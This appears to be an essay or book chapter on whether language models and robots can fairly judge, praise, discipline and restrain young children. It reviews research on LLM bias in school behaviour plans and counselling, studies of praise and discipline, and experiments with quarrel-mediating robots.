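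The 13 models included GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitability for the age group and moral guidance. The models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 when nothing suggested that a child was asking. When their instructions gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8, and Qwen-3.6-27B reached 4.98.

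The models could adapt to children much better than their default answers suggested, but they had to be told that the user was a child. Even then, the less capable models remained relatively weak on school conduct. When the age was not given, answers that enabled unsafe behaviour were concentrated in that subject. In simulated five-turn conversations, the less capable models' answers tended to get worse as the "child", played by another model, kept asking. Giving the age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

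Arif and colleagues had two reviewers with psychological training check the questions and the marking scheme, but they did not calibrate the marks directly against experts' scores. A score of 4.98 therefore means that another model gave nearly full marks.

### Intention against outcome

None of these tests varies a person's intention while keeping the result the same, which is the comparison that matters most for Sharkey's argument. Malle and Nelson made this comparison with people, using the colleague who got an early telephone call that was made either on purpose or through a switchboard error. A version for language models could use four stories about Oscar. In two of them, he tries to knock down Ruth's tower and either succeeds or misses. In the other two, he trips, and the tower either falls or stays up.

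A model that judged only by results would blame the child whenever the tower fell. One that gave proper weight to intention would excuse the accident but still disapprove of a failed attempt to knock the tower down. Researchers could add the harder case of carelessness, which young children often mistake for malice, and reword each story to check whether the judgements stay the same.

Even a perfect result would show only that the model takes intention into account, because the stories would have to state or strongly hint at what Oscar was trying to do. Inferring his intention from his behaviour is a separate task, and the studies of classroom and home recordings gave little reassurance that machines can do it.

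### When nobody has written the case down

Learned judgement answers much of the fourth premise. If a teacher types that a new boy has a tic and has just hit the child beside him, a language model's response can take the tic into account without any programmer having written an exception. The response can also include a question about whether the two children were playing. Sharkey is right that programmers can't anticipate everything that happens in a classroom, but a machine can now respond sensibly to situations they didn't anticipate.

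But the teacher had to notice the tic and think it worth mentioning. In a live scene, the machine would have to do that itself, from sound and pictures, while several other things were going on. The clutter in the 2026 test consisted of clear written descriptions, but a camera doesn't provide descriptions such as "his arm jerked and he looked surprised". Kilov and colleagues say that their results concern reasoning about cases in text and can't establish competence in practice. They also ran their models with reasoning effort set to high, which may take longer than a teacher has before the next push.

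Researchers could measure how much a model's judgements depend on the written description. They could film ordinary incidents in a nursery, ask experienced staff to describe each one in writing, and give a model the description in one trial and the recording in another. If its judgements were sensible with the descriptions but not with the recordings, the weakness would be in recognising what had happened rather than in judging it, and a person would still have to describe the incidents.

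## Whether machines treat children more evenly than adults do

The best argument for letting a machine judge children is that adults judge them unfairly. Sharkey acknowledges that people who had a bad time with their own teachers might prefer a robot, because it "would not be prejudiced, vindictive or angry". It also wouldn't get tired by the end of the school day or have a favourite pupil.

People have made the same case for machines in care work and in war. *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children* (Borenstein and Pearson, 2013) suggests that robot caregivers would be free of some human failings. Robots lack empathy, so they also lack what Borenstein and Pearson call its dark side, which includes indifference and even sadism, as in a cruel teacher who knows which remark will hurt.

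Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor for military robots, makes the argument in most detail in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Robots need not get angry, and Arkin thinks they could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. A teacher who has decided that Oscar is a troublemaker may do the same when she hears a tower fall.

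Arkin expects robots to behave better than human soldiers in battle, though not perfectly. By that standard, a machine in charge of children would only have to be fairer than the adults who would otherwise do the job.

Sharkey replies that the people who build a robot can make it unfair without meaning to. In 2009, Hewlett-Packard's webcams could track white faces but not black ones. The developers hadn't noticed the problem, and the company later fixed it. She expects speech recognition to work less well for children with strong regional accents. Suppose the software mishears 4% of one group's remarks and 12% of another's, and one mishearing in ten makes an innocent remark sound rude. Out of 1,000 innocent remarks from each group, the machine would wrongly flag 4 from the first group and 12 from the second as rude, even though it applied the same rule to both.

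Arkin is talking about motives and Sharkey about results, so they could both be right. A machine with no grudge against anyone can still treat some children worse than others. Arkin also wrote that dividing people into good guys and bad guys was alien to artificial intelligence and would probably remain so. That claim was reasonable for programs that check stored constraints, but language models learn from what people have written, including the prejudices in it.

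### Equal treatment and identical treatment

Equal treatment means giving children the same response when their cases are alike in every way that matters. It differs from identical treatment, which means giving the same response to the same behaviour, whatever else is different about the children. If a teacher calls the class in from the playground and both Ruth and a deaf boy stay outside, telling them both off would be identical treatment, but it would be unfair to the boy, who didn't hear her.

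Anyone checking whether a machine is fair therefore has to decide first which differences matter. A child's race or accent shouldn't affect whether she gets a telling-off, but her age or a disability often should. It is harder to decide whether family circumstances should count. A shove hurts just as much if the child who gave it comes from a poor home, but a teacher who knows he has had no breakfast may find a better way to help him.

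Bias can also affect how adults judge relevant facts, such as a child's age. Gilliam, Maupin and colleagues (2016), in *Do Early Educators’ Implicit Biases Regarding Sex and Race Relate to Behavior*, cite a study in which undergraduates looked at pictures of children of about ten and judged the Black children to be, on average, 4.5 years older than they were. An adult who reasonably expects more of older children will be too hard on a ten-year-old they think is fourteen. Software that estimated ages from a camera image could make the same mistake.

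### How evenly adults treat children

Black pupils in the United States are more than three times as likely as white pupils to be suspended or expelled, according to Stanford University (2015). School records alone can't show how much of this gap comes from adults' judgement, but experiments can keep the behaviour the same and change only the child.

In *Two Strikes*, Okonofua and Eberhardt (2015) gave teachers the disciplinary record of a fictional boy who had misbehaved twice in minor ways, such as disturbing the class. Some teachers saw a stereotypically Black name on the record and others a stereotypically white one. The racial gap appeared after the second incident, when teachers felt more troubled by the Black boy's behaviour and were more likely to recommend severe punishment for him.

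In a second experiment, researchers asked teachers whether the two incidents were part of a pattern, and how likely they would be to suspend the boy at some point. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Discipline Gap*, the results supported the researchers' suspicion that teachers are quicker to see a pattern in a Black pupil's misbehaviour.

It is reasonable to consider a first offence when interpreting a second, just as the calculation about Amina's shout included her behaviour on other days. The teachers in these experiments seem to have lowered their opinion of one group of boys faster. A teacher would find this hard to notice in herself, because teachers are normally sterner the second time.

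A machine could count second offences in the same way for everyone. But somebody first has to notice and record an offence, and adults may not watch all children equally. Gilliam and colleagues tested this with 132 people recruited at a conference for early-years staff, most of them classroom teachers. A device tracked the participants' eyes while they watched twelve 30-second clips of preschoolers, none of which contained any challenging behaviour. The researchers told them that the study was about how teachers detect challenging behaviour, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw something that might become a problem.

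Staff spent more time looking at Black children, especially Black boys. Black staff looked at the Black boys even more than white staff did. When the researchers showed photographs of four of the children and asked which had needed the most attention, 42% chose the Black boy, 34% the white boy, 13% the white girl and 10% the Black girl. On this question the child's sex mattered much more than race, since 76% chose a boy and 52% a Black child. The photographs showed only one child of each race and sex, so some of the difference may be due to those particular children.

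Unequal watching can produce an unequal record even if the teacher reports honestly. Suppose two boys each snatch a toy ten times in a morning, and the teacher is watching one of them 40% of the time and the other 20%. She will see about four snatches by the first boy and two by the second, and conclude that the first is twice as bad. A camera that covers the whole room has an advantage here because it doesn't have to choose whom to watch. The advantage disappears if the software loses track of darker faces, as the webcams did.

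In the second part of the study, the same staff read about a four-year-old who hit, snatched and threw things, and who was named DeShawn, Jake, Latoya or Emily. The child's implied race made no clear difference to whether they recommended suspension or expulsion. They rated the white children's behaviour as slightly more severe, though this could have been chance. Gilliam and colleagues discuss the possibility that staff expect worse behaviour from Black children and so judge them by a lower standard. Some of the staff also read about the child's difficult home life. This made them rate the behaviour as less severe if the child was of their own race, and more severe otherwise.

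Adults are therefore a poor standard of fairness, though not uniformly so, and their unfairness isn't always in the expected direction. Both studies also gave people very little information. A teacher who has known DeShawn for a year may rely less on what his name suggests.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Teachers already use AI to decide how to respond to difficult pupils. Google and the education company MagicSchool have offered tools that suggest ways to manage a child's behaviour. In August 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology for young people, published a test of them.

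Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that testers gave each tool the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with white-sounding names and 50 times with Black-sounding names, half of them male and half female.

For Annie, Google's Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching him other ways to behave, but did not mention positive reinforcement. Common Sense Media concluded that, across the whole sample, both tools were more punitive towards pupils with Black-sounding names. EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI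 Tools* (2025) adds that girls with white-sounding names got more supportive answers and that pupils with Black-sounding names got shorter ones.

Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that the plans for pupils with Black-sounding names had looked "pretty good" one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the two whole sets. A teacher who asks for a plan for Kareem never sees the one Annie would have got, so telling her to check the plan carefully won't solve this problem.

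Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the result, but Google turned off the shortcut to its tool in Google Classroom while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter pupils' names.

The companies' denials are hard to weigh. A language model can write a different plan each time it gets the same request, so the three examples are weak evidence on their own. Even the full test had only about 25 names for each combination of race and sex. The companies may have used different prompts or a later version of the model, or the original differences may have been partly due to chance. It is also debatable whether an immediate response to a child who is hitting people is harsher than a non-escalating one, since a good teacher would probably want both. In a stronger test, experienced staff would rate the plans without seeing the names.

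Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends against using AI to write behaviour plans at all, and not only because of the racial comparison. A good plan draws on several sources of information over a long period, and these tools work from very little. Torney told Chalkbeat that companies should consider removing the tools until they can improve them. The organisation is more positive about other uses, such as producing several versions of an assignment. It rated AI teaching assistants a moderate risk overall (Common Sense Media, 2025).

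### Six models and 243,000 answers

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that tested whether the amount of information matters. The researchers told six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. Each model read a short description of a pupil and answered a four-option multiple-choice question about that pupil.

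The researchers wrote 900 descriptions, covering ten situations (such as choosing a college or referring a pupil for discipline) at nine levels of detail. They made 15 versions of each description, changing only the words identifying the pupil. One version said "a student", and the other 14 gave the pupil's race and sex, social class or immigrant background. Each model answered three questions about each version, giving 40,500 answers per model and 243,000 in all.

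Each answer counts as a score from 1 to 4. The measure of bias is a subtraction:

Δ = average score for the group − average score for "a student"

On the scale for planning life after school, 1 meant a job in the service industry and 4 a professional career. When the models had no information about the pupil except the label, low-income pupils scored 0.59 below "a student" and affluent pupils 0.39 above, a gap of almost a full point between the two groups.

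The bias was 0.19 when the descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they contained concrete figures, averaging the size of the difference across groups regardless of its direction. A difference of 0.19 is equivalent to the label moving 19 in every 100 answers by one step. A vague description might call the pupil "hardworking and engaged in class", while a concrete one might give an average grade of 2.8 out of 4, attendance of 88% and no disciplinary problems. For the racial groups, the bias fell from 0.15 with only a label to 0.06 with average grades and attendance.

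Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that the models fill in missing information with what they associate with the group. That fits the results, though a pupil's grades may also determine some answers so strongly that nothing else could change them much.

These averages compare each group with an unlabelled student, not with another group, so they can show a bias even when the model treats two groups alike. If a Black pupil and a white pupil both score 0.3 above "a student", the measure records a bias of 0.3 for each. When a description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", nearly every labelled group did score higher than "a student". Black girls also scored 0.37 above "a student" in college counselling when the models had only the label. Adamczyk and colleagues think that training meant to prevent prejudice may have overcorrected.

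### What the discipline questions can show

The three questions about a disciplinary referral were how severe the response should be, how far to trust the pupil's explanation, and whether the problem came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. In six of the ten situations, answers to the three questions were correlated strongly enough for the researchers to average them, but the disciplinary referral was not one of the six.

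A counsellor can believe a boy's explanation and still think he needs a warning. Also, a high score for trust is good for the pupil, while a high score for severity is bad. An average of the three scores would have meant very little, so the researchers analysed each question separately. They combined the answers about effort with answers to the same question in the other three situations, and the answers about trust with those from the one other situation that asked about it.

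The question about severity appeared only under discipline, and the paper reports no result for it. The most severe option was a formal warning, so the question could not have shown whether the models would suspend some pupils more readily than others. The experiment is good evidence that labels affect what models expect of pupils, but it leaves open whether labels affect punishment.

The question about effort is the closest to a judgement of intention. On this question, more information did not simply reduce the bias. The table shows how far the scores for two groups differed from the score for "a student". A negative figure means that the models put more of the blame on lack of effort.

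| Pupil | Vague praise | Average grades and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| From an immigrant family | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| Working-class | −0.23 | +0.29 |

When the description contained vague praise, the models judged these pupils more harshly than "a student" with the same description. When it reported average grades and attendance, they were more sympathetic to these pupils, and the difference was slightly larger. Whether the sympathy is unfair depends on whether family background is relevant to the question. A pupil who gets average grades while learning English may well be held back by circumstances, and a good counsellor would consider that. But the models had only a label, and many children from immigrant families speak English well.

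### Differences between models

The six models differed so much that it makes little sense to ask how biased AI is in general. GPT-5.2 was the most even. Its answers differed significantly from those for "a student" for only one of the 14 groups, working-class pupils. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between rich and poor pupils. DeepSeek Reasoner favoured every racial group, including white pupils, over "a student", and concrete figures did not reduce this. DeepSeek Chat, from the same company, was close to the average of all six.

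This suggests that developers can train a model to be fairly even, which is encouraging. But it also means a school can't assume that one model is fair because another passed a test.

None of these studies gave the same disciplinary cases to teachers and models to compare how evenly they treat children. GPT-5.2 may well be more even than most teachers, but these studies can't establish that. They do show that a machine isn't impartial just because it has no feelings, so anyone applying Arkin's argument to a particular machine would have to test that machine.

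### A machine that has only just met the child

A robot on its first day in a nursery would know little about the children, much like the models given vague descriptions. It might see a girl for ten seconds as she pulls a scarf away from another child. It would know her appearance, her voice and perhaps her name, but not that the scarf was hers or that she is usually gentle. If it worked as these models do, assumptions about children like her would influence it most when it knew this little.

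Giving the machine more information should help, but the information has to be reliable. In the experiment, the concrete details for a weak pupil included "two disciplinary incidents", presented as if they were as objective as attendance. In a real school, that number depends partly on which children the adults were watching and which muttered replies they counted as defiance. A machine that used the number could pass on the adults' bias while appearing to rely on facts. It could avoid some of this bias by keeping its own longer record, but that would mean recording small children for months.

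Designers could instead hide details that shouldn't affect the machine's judgement. A teacher typing a request can easily leave out names, but a robot in the room sees and hears the child. The system for university classrooms that reduced each student to 25 points on the body would conceal skin colour, but it would also conceal a hearing aid, which the machine would need to detect to be fair to the deaf boy in the playground.

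When the machine doesn't yet know the girls well, it could also ask them both what happened and withhold blame, like a teacher who didn't see it. That would limit the damage from a wrong assumption about either girl, though the machine could still be unfair in smaller ways, such as whom it asks first or whose answer it understands.

Models are easier to test for bias than teachers because researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times, changing only the label. A school could require this test before using a model, and it would need to be repeated whenever the company changed the model. A developer who found a bias could correct it everywhere at once. If the bias went uncorrected, however, a child could face it in every classroom, whereas a child with an unfair teacher may have a fairer one the next year.

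## Praise, discipline and restraint

A machine could judge a child's behaviour correctly and still respond to it badly. Suppose Ruth snatches a spade from Oscar in the sandpit. She wanted it and knew he was digging with it. One teacher would make her give it back. Another would wait, because Oscar has already picked up a bucket and the two children settled a similar argument yesterday without help. The teachers agree about what Ruth did and why, but expect different things to happen next.

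They also have more to choose from than praise and blame.

| Response | What the adult does | What the adult takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Says something good about the child, or about what she did or made | She deserves the approval |
| Reward | Gives her something she wants because of what she did | She deserves it, and it won't become her only reason |
| Discipline | Tries to teach her not to repeat an act | She shouldn't do it again, and can learn not to |
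| Punishment | Imposes something unpleasant because she did wrong | She was at fault |
| Restraint | Physically prevents her from doing something | Something worse would happen otherwise |
| Waiting | Watches a little longer before deciding | Nothing serious will happen in the meantime |
| Ignoring | Deliberately doesn't react | A reaction would do no good, or would encourage her |
| Asking | Gets her account of what happened | Her answer could change the decision |

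Discipline includes punishment, but also explanations such as "Oscar was using that". Restraint can look like punishment, but an adult who grabs a toddler's hood at the kerb isn't accusing him of anything. A program that sorted every act into good or bad, then praised or scolded, would never use the last three rows of the table, although good teachers probably spend much of the day on the responses in those rows.

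### Praise for being clever

Adults choose a response partly for its effect on the child, which can be hard to predict even when the response is praise. Many parents believe that telling children they are clever makes them keen to learn. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) tested this belief on 128 American children aged 10 to 12.

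1. Each child spent four minutes on a set of ten puzzles. Whatever the real score, the experimenter said that the child had done very well.
2. Some children then heard "You must be smart at these problems", and others "You must have worked hard at these problems". The rest heard nothing more.
3. The children said what kind of problem they would like next. They could pick ones that would make them look good, or ones they would learn a lot from.
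4. They tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them that they had done a lot worse.
5. They did a third set, which was about as hard as the first.

| | Praised as smart | Praised for hard work | No further comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems that would make them look good | 67% | 8% | About half |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Change in score from first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

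In *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, Corpus and Good (2020) suggest that a child who takes success to mean she is smart will likely conclude that failure means she is dumb.

Two later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (Li and Bates, 2019) reports three studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. In the first, a close copy of the original, the type of praise made a barely significant difference to scores after failure (p = 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). It made no significant difference to any of the eight measures of motivation and of how children explained their failure. The other two found no benefit.

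Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, in *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, tested 150 American seven- and eight-year-olds over Zoom. They found no detectable difference between praise for effort and praise for ability in how the children coped with failing a puzzle. With only 30 children in each group, however, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that praise for effort was better than no praise. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also list several earlier experiments, some with preschoolers, that did find an advantage for praising effort. They cite other research suggesting that such praise may backfire with teenagers, who can take it as a sign that an adult thinks they lack ability.

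The effect may be real, but it is probably smaller or less reliable than the figures of 67% and 8% suggest. A programmer who read only the 1998 paper might have built in a rule to praise effort and never ability. That rule would probably do little harm to a seven-year-old, but it might not do much good.

### One extra word

In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, to read short descriptions of children and write down what they would say to each child. The researchers counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". Of the praise for children with low self-esteem, 33% was inflated, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem.

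The researchers then tested what inflated praise does. At a Dutch science museum, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note from a "professional painter". Some notes said the drawing was beautiful, others said it was incredibly beautiful, and the rest had no comment on it. The children then chose between easy pictures to copy and difficult ones that would teach them more. Those with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures after "incredibly beautiful" than after "beautiful", and those with high self-esteem chose more. In Ohio State University's *When Being Called 'Incredibly Good' is Bad for Children* (2014), Brummelman suggests that a child who is told she did incredibly well may think she always has to do that well.

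Adults tend to give the strongest praise to the children it is most likely to discourage. The harm was clear only for children whose self-esteem was well below average, perhaps the lowest tenth, so this doesn't show that adding "incredibly" to praise is bad for children in general.

Plain praise doesn't suit everyone either. Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, had 202 children copy a line in virtual reality without seeing what they drew. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well!", "You did incredibly well!" or neither. After the plain version, children with lower self-esteem experimented more when an attempt failed, but those with higher self-esteem experimented less. The effects were small.

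Praise can also affect how other children who hear it see the pupil. *You did incredibly well!* reports that 79% of children thought a pupil who got inflated praise was less smart than one who got modest praise. A robot that called a pupil's every answer amazing could therefore lower his reputation, even though the praise was meant to encourage him.

Language models can recognise praise that follows textbook advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, collected 216 compliments that tutors wrote to an imaginary student who had just solved a maths problem. GPT-4 agreed with expert labels of "effective" or "not effective" 88% of the time, though labelling every compliment effective would have scored 72%. People working alone scored about 70% on a selection where labelling them all effective would have scored 65%, and trained tutors did no better than other people.

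But the experts' guidelines favoured praise for effort over praise for ability, so the model learned a standard that rests partly on disputed research. It also had no information about the student's self-esteem, which Brummelman's experiments suggest it would need. A teacher who has watched a girl tear up her drawings has some idea of her self-esteem.

### Explaining the harm

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways in which parents discipline children. If Ruth's father saw her take the spade, he might use any of them:

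- **Power assertion** relies on force or threats: "Give it back or we're going home."
- **Love withdrawal** makes affection depend on behaviour: "I don't want to talk to you when you're like this."
- **Induction** explains the effect on the other person: "Oscar was digging with that, and now he's sad."

*Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022) sets out Hoffman's reasons for preferring induction. Induction directs Ruth's attention to Oscar, so she may feel sympathy for him and see that she caused his distress. A threat may get the spade back faster, but it can leave her thinking about her own fear or her anger with her father. Hoffman thought the explanation also had to stir the child's feelings enough for her to listen, but not so much that she became anxious.

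The evidence mostly fits this. *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* reports a study of 78 pupils aged about 11 to 14. Those whose parents relied more on induction than on power were more empathic, and the more empathic children were more helpful. Yavuz and colleagues questioned the carers of 301 Canadian children aged four, six and eight, and also found that children whose carers used more induction tended to be more sympathetic, and that more sympathetic children tended to be more helpful.

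Neither study assigned parents to a method, so the children could have influenced which methods their parents used. Parents may reason more with a sympathetic child because reasoning works on her. In the Canadian study, carers described both their discipline and their child's behaviour, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

Researchers disagree more about telling a child that her behaviour was disappointing. Yavuz and colleagues found that this practice was associated with more sympathy in children at ages six and eight, but not at four. They also cite research in several cultures that linked the practice to more aggression and anxiety in children aged eight to twelve.

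Induction looks like the easiest of the three for a machine to do well. A language model can produce the sentence about Oscar's spade, and the sentence is true whether Ruth snatched the spade out of spite or thought he had finished with it. The machine would have to detect that Oscar was upset and identify what had upset him, but it would not have to judge Ruth's motive. It is harder to say whether the words would stir her feelings if they came from a machine.

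### Managing children and holding them to account

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave an influential account of what praise and blame are for in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". He started from ordinary reactions to how other people treat us, such as gratitude, resentment and hurt feelings. These reactions are part of dealing with someone as a person who can be expected to show good will. He contrasted these reactions with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage, treat or train.

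Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. "He tripped" means that Oscar showed no ill will this time, though he could still be at fault another day. "He's only two" means that he isn't yet someone to resent at all.

Strawson thought that people bringing up small children can't treat them purely as responsible people or purely as people to be managed and trained. A child is becoming able to answer for what he does, but he isn't able to yet. Carers therefore compromise between the two attitudes, and gradually hold him more responsible as he grows.

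When a teacher says "That wasn't kind" to four-year-old Ruth, the teacher is partly training Ruth and partly speaking to her as someone who could have known better. If a baby had pulled Oscar's hair, the teacher would only be managing the situation, but she would expect a reply from an eight-year-old like Amina.

### Whether a machine's approval means anything

A machine can manage children in Strawson's sense. It can give out stickers, sound a buzzer or turn off a game, and each of these may change what a child does. It is less clear whether a machine can supply the other half of the compromise, which is to respond to the child with feeling. A teacher's "well done" normally expresses her pleasure at what a child has done. If a machine feels no such pleasure, its "well done" may only signal that the child did the right thing.

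Psychologists have their own reasons for separating praise from signals. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002) argues against defining praise as verbal reinforcement, and says its benefits depend partly on whether the child finds it sincere. The virtual reality experiment included both praise and signals. After every attempt, the computer turned the line green with a cheerful noise or red with a buzzer, so the children already had feedback on 30 attempts when a parent spoke. "You did well!" added hardly any information, but it still changed how some of them responded to failure. The computer never gave the praise, so the experiment can't show that it had to come from a parent.

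The museum experiment suggests otherwise. The painter did not exist and nobody had admired the children's drawings, but the notes still changed what the children chose to do, so the effect must have depended on what they believed. By the same reasoning, a robot's praise could affect a child who thought the robot was pleased with her, whether or not it could be pleased.

Some children might think a robot has mental states. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which about two-thirds of preschoolers attributed mental states to AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. The children said much the same about a stuffed dog, so their answers are hard to interpret, since some may have been pretending. Their behaviour towards the two differed more than their answers did. The researchers counted 184 instances of mistreating the stuffed dog and 39 of mistreating the robot.

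A designer could exploit this by having the robot say that it is proud or sad, but at least some teaching works without pretending that the robot has feelings. The University of Chicago's *How Chicago Robot Tutors Are Teaching SEL Effectively* describes an experiment with 52 pupils on social and emotional learning, the school subject that covers empathy and conflict. Some pupils learned from robots with invented feelings and friends, and others from robots that said they had neither. Both groups mastered more than pupils who had only the usual classroom lessons, and pupils taught by the second kind of robot often used more of the lesson's vocabulary. However, learning about empathy from a robot is different from getting its approval.

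Strawson's word "rehearsals" suggests that a machine could play a modest part by supplying the other lines while a child practises. Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, had 12 children aged 9 to 11 practise settling a scripted quarrel between pupils. For six children, two small crocheted robots played the pupils, while the other six had only voices and pictures on a tablet. Most of the children liked the activity, but the robots made no significant difference to quiz scores or to how the children saw their own conduct. With so few children, only a very large difference would have been significant.

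A machine could also pass on an adult's approval. If it says to Ruth, "I'll tell your teacher that you shared the spade", she can expect a reaction from somebody who cares about her, provided that the teacher gets the message and responds.

### Standing to rebuke

Blame raises a further difficulty, because people object to criticism from the wrong person even when it is accurate. Philosophers say that such a critic lacks standing. Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

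1. A rebuke does more than tell a child that an act was wrong. It demands something from her, such as an apology or an effort to do better.
2. Only someone in the right position may make that demand. A stranger on a bus has little business telling Ruth off for her table manners, and a teacher who snatches things from children is badly placed to rebuke her for snatching.
3. The right position requires being answerable to other people in turn.
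4. A machine isn't answerable in that way. If it wrongly accuses Ruth, it can print the word "sorry", but it has nothing to make amends with.

So a machine has no standing to rebuke a child.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. A teenage babysitter has the authority to tell Ruth off mainly because her parents asked him to look after her, and perhaps they could give a robot the same authority. But her parents can also tell the babysitter off, or never ask him back, and he would mind. If they object to what a robot does, they have to complain to its owner or manufacturer.

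A critic who lacks standing can still be right. In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), G. A. Cohen accepted that a hypocrite's charge may be true. A swimming pool's "No running" sign has no standing of its own, but children can follow it because it comes from the pool's managers. A robot could similarly remind children of someone else's demand by saying "Your teacher's rule is that we ask first", and such reminders would be enough in many nursery situations.

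Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues think robots should go further. In "Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot" (2020), they draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should be willing to rebuke people who ask it to do something wrong, even when that is impolite. They expect this to help people reflect and develop their own virtues. They also worry about what happens when a robot doesn't object, because experiments by Ryan Jackson and Williams had found that a robot could weaken people's sense that an act was wrong merely by asking them to clarify an immoral command, as though it might then obey.

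Jackson, Williams and Ruchen Wen also argue that the severity of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. In their experiment, people found badly matched refusals too polite or too harsh, and liked the robot less.

This work is mostly about adults giving orders to a robot, so the problem of standing is less acute. If Oscar tells a robot to knock down Ruth's tower, it can refuse and explain that she would be upset. It needs no authority over him to do that, because he has asked it to take part, but it would need authority to tell him off for something he did without its help. An adult can also dismiss a mistaken rebuke from a machine, while a four-year-old may believe he has been bad.

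### A robot that interrupts quarrels

Adults often deal with a quarrel by helping the children find a solution, without blaming anyone. Solace Shen, Petr Slovak and Malte Jung tried this with a robot in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (2018). They paired 64 children aged three to six for a 50-minute play session with Keepon, a small, yellow, rubber-skinned robot that can nod, rock and bounce.

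Travers (2018), in *How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less*, explains that the researchers made quarrels likely by including only one ice cream cone and one controller for a remote-control car among the toys. With half of the pairs, Keepon only ran the session and told the children when to change activity. With the other pairs, it also stepped in when both children wanted the same toy. It got their attention, told them it saw a conflict and asked how they could all get what they wanted. If they had no ideas, it suggested some, such as taking turns or trading.

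Children whose robot intervened were about four times as likely to resolve a conflict constructively. Shen and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit came from the robot pointing out that a conflict had begun.

But a person in another room controlled Keepon, watching and listening through its cameras and microphone. That person, not the robot, noticed when two children talking loudly over a toy car had stopped playing and started quarrelling, which is the hardest part of the task for a machine. An experimenter also stayed with the children throughout. Most of the children came from fairly well-off homes.

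The help may not have depended on a robot either. *Mediation as a method of parent intervention in children's disputes* (2004) reports that when researchers trained mothers to mediate between children aged five to eight, the children reasoned and talked about feelings more than those in other families.

*A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children* (Gillet, van den Bos and Leite, 2020) describes a later robot that assessed the children itself. It estimated how well a group was collaborating and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. In a test with 39 children, 13 of whom had arrived in Sweden within the previous two years, the newcomers became more outgoing and collaboration increased among the other children. The robot was meant to stop children from leaving one another out, though, and no one seems to have tested a machine that detects and mediates quarrels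 by itself yet.

Such a machine would be worth testing because mediation avoids several of the problems with rebukes. The robot doesn't have to work out who grabbed the controller first or whether anyone meant to be unkind, and it accuses nobody if it mistakes a noisy game for a quarrel. It would still have to recognise when one child was bullying another, because it would be unfair to ask a frightened, bullied child to suggest a compromise.

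### Traffic and doughnuts

Questions and suggestions are no use if a child is running towards a road. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that could predict danger and warn the child, then ask why it should only warn her. It could take matches out of her hands, stand between her and a fire, or hold her back. It would be hard to argue that a robot should let her run into heavy traffic if it could stop her.

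Their other example is a robot that takes a girl's doughnuts away to keep her from becoming obese. They fear a slippery slope from the first kind of case to "authoritarian robotics" and say the problem is trusting a robot to decide what is dangerous.

Restraining a child raises two different problems, one of perception and one of authority. A robot can recognise a doughnut much more easily than a child who is about to run into the road. But even if the robot is right about the doughnut, and right that too many are bad for a girl, most people would still object to it stopping her, because that decision belongs to her and her parents.

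The car could kill the girl within seconds, while one doughnut does almost no harm and she can eat less tomorrow. There is time to ask her mother about the doughnut but not about the car. Almost all parents want their children kept out of traffic, but they disagree about sweets. However, if the girl has a severe nut allergy and the doughnut has almonds on it, the robot should treat it much as it treats the car.

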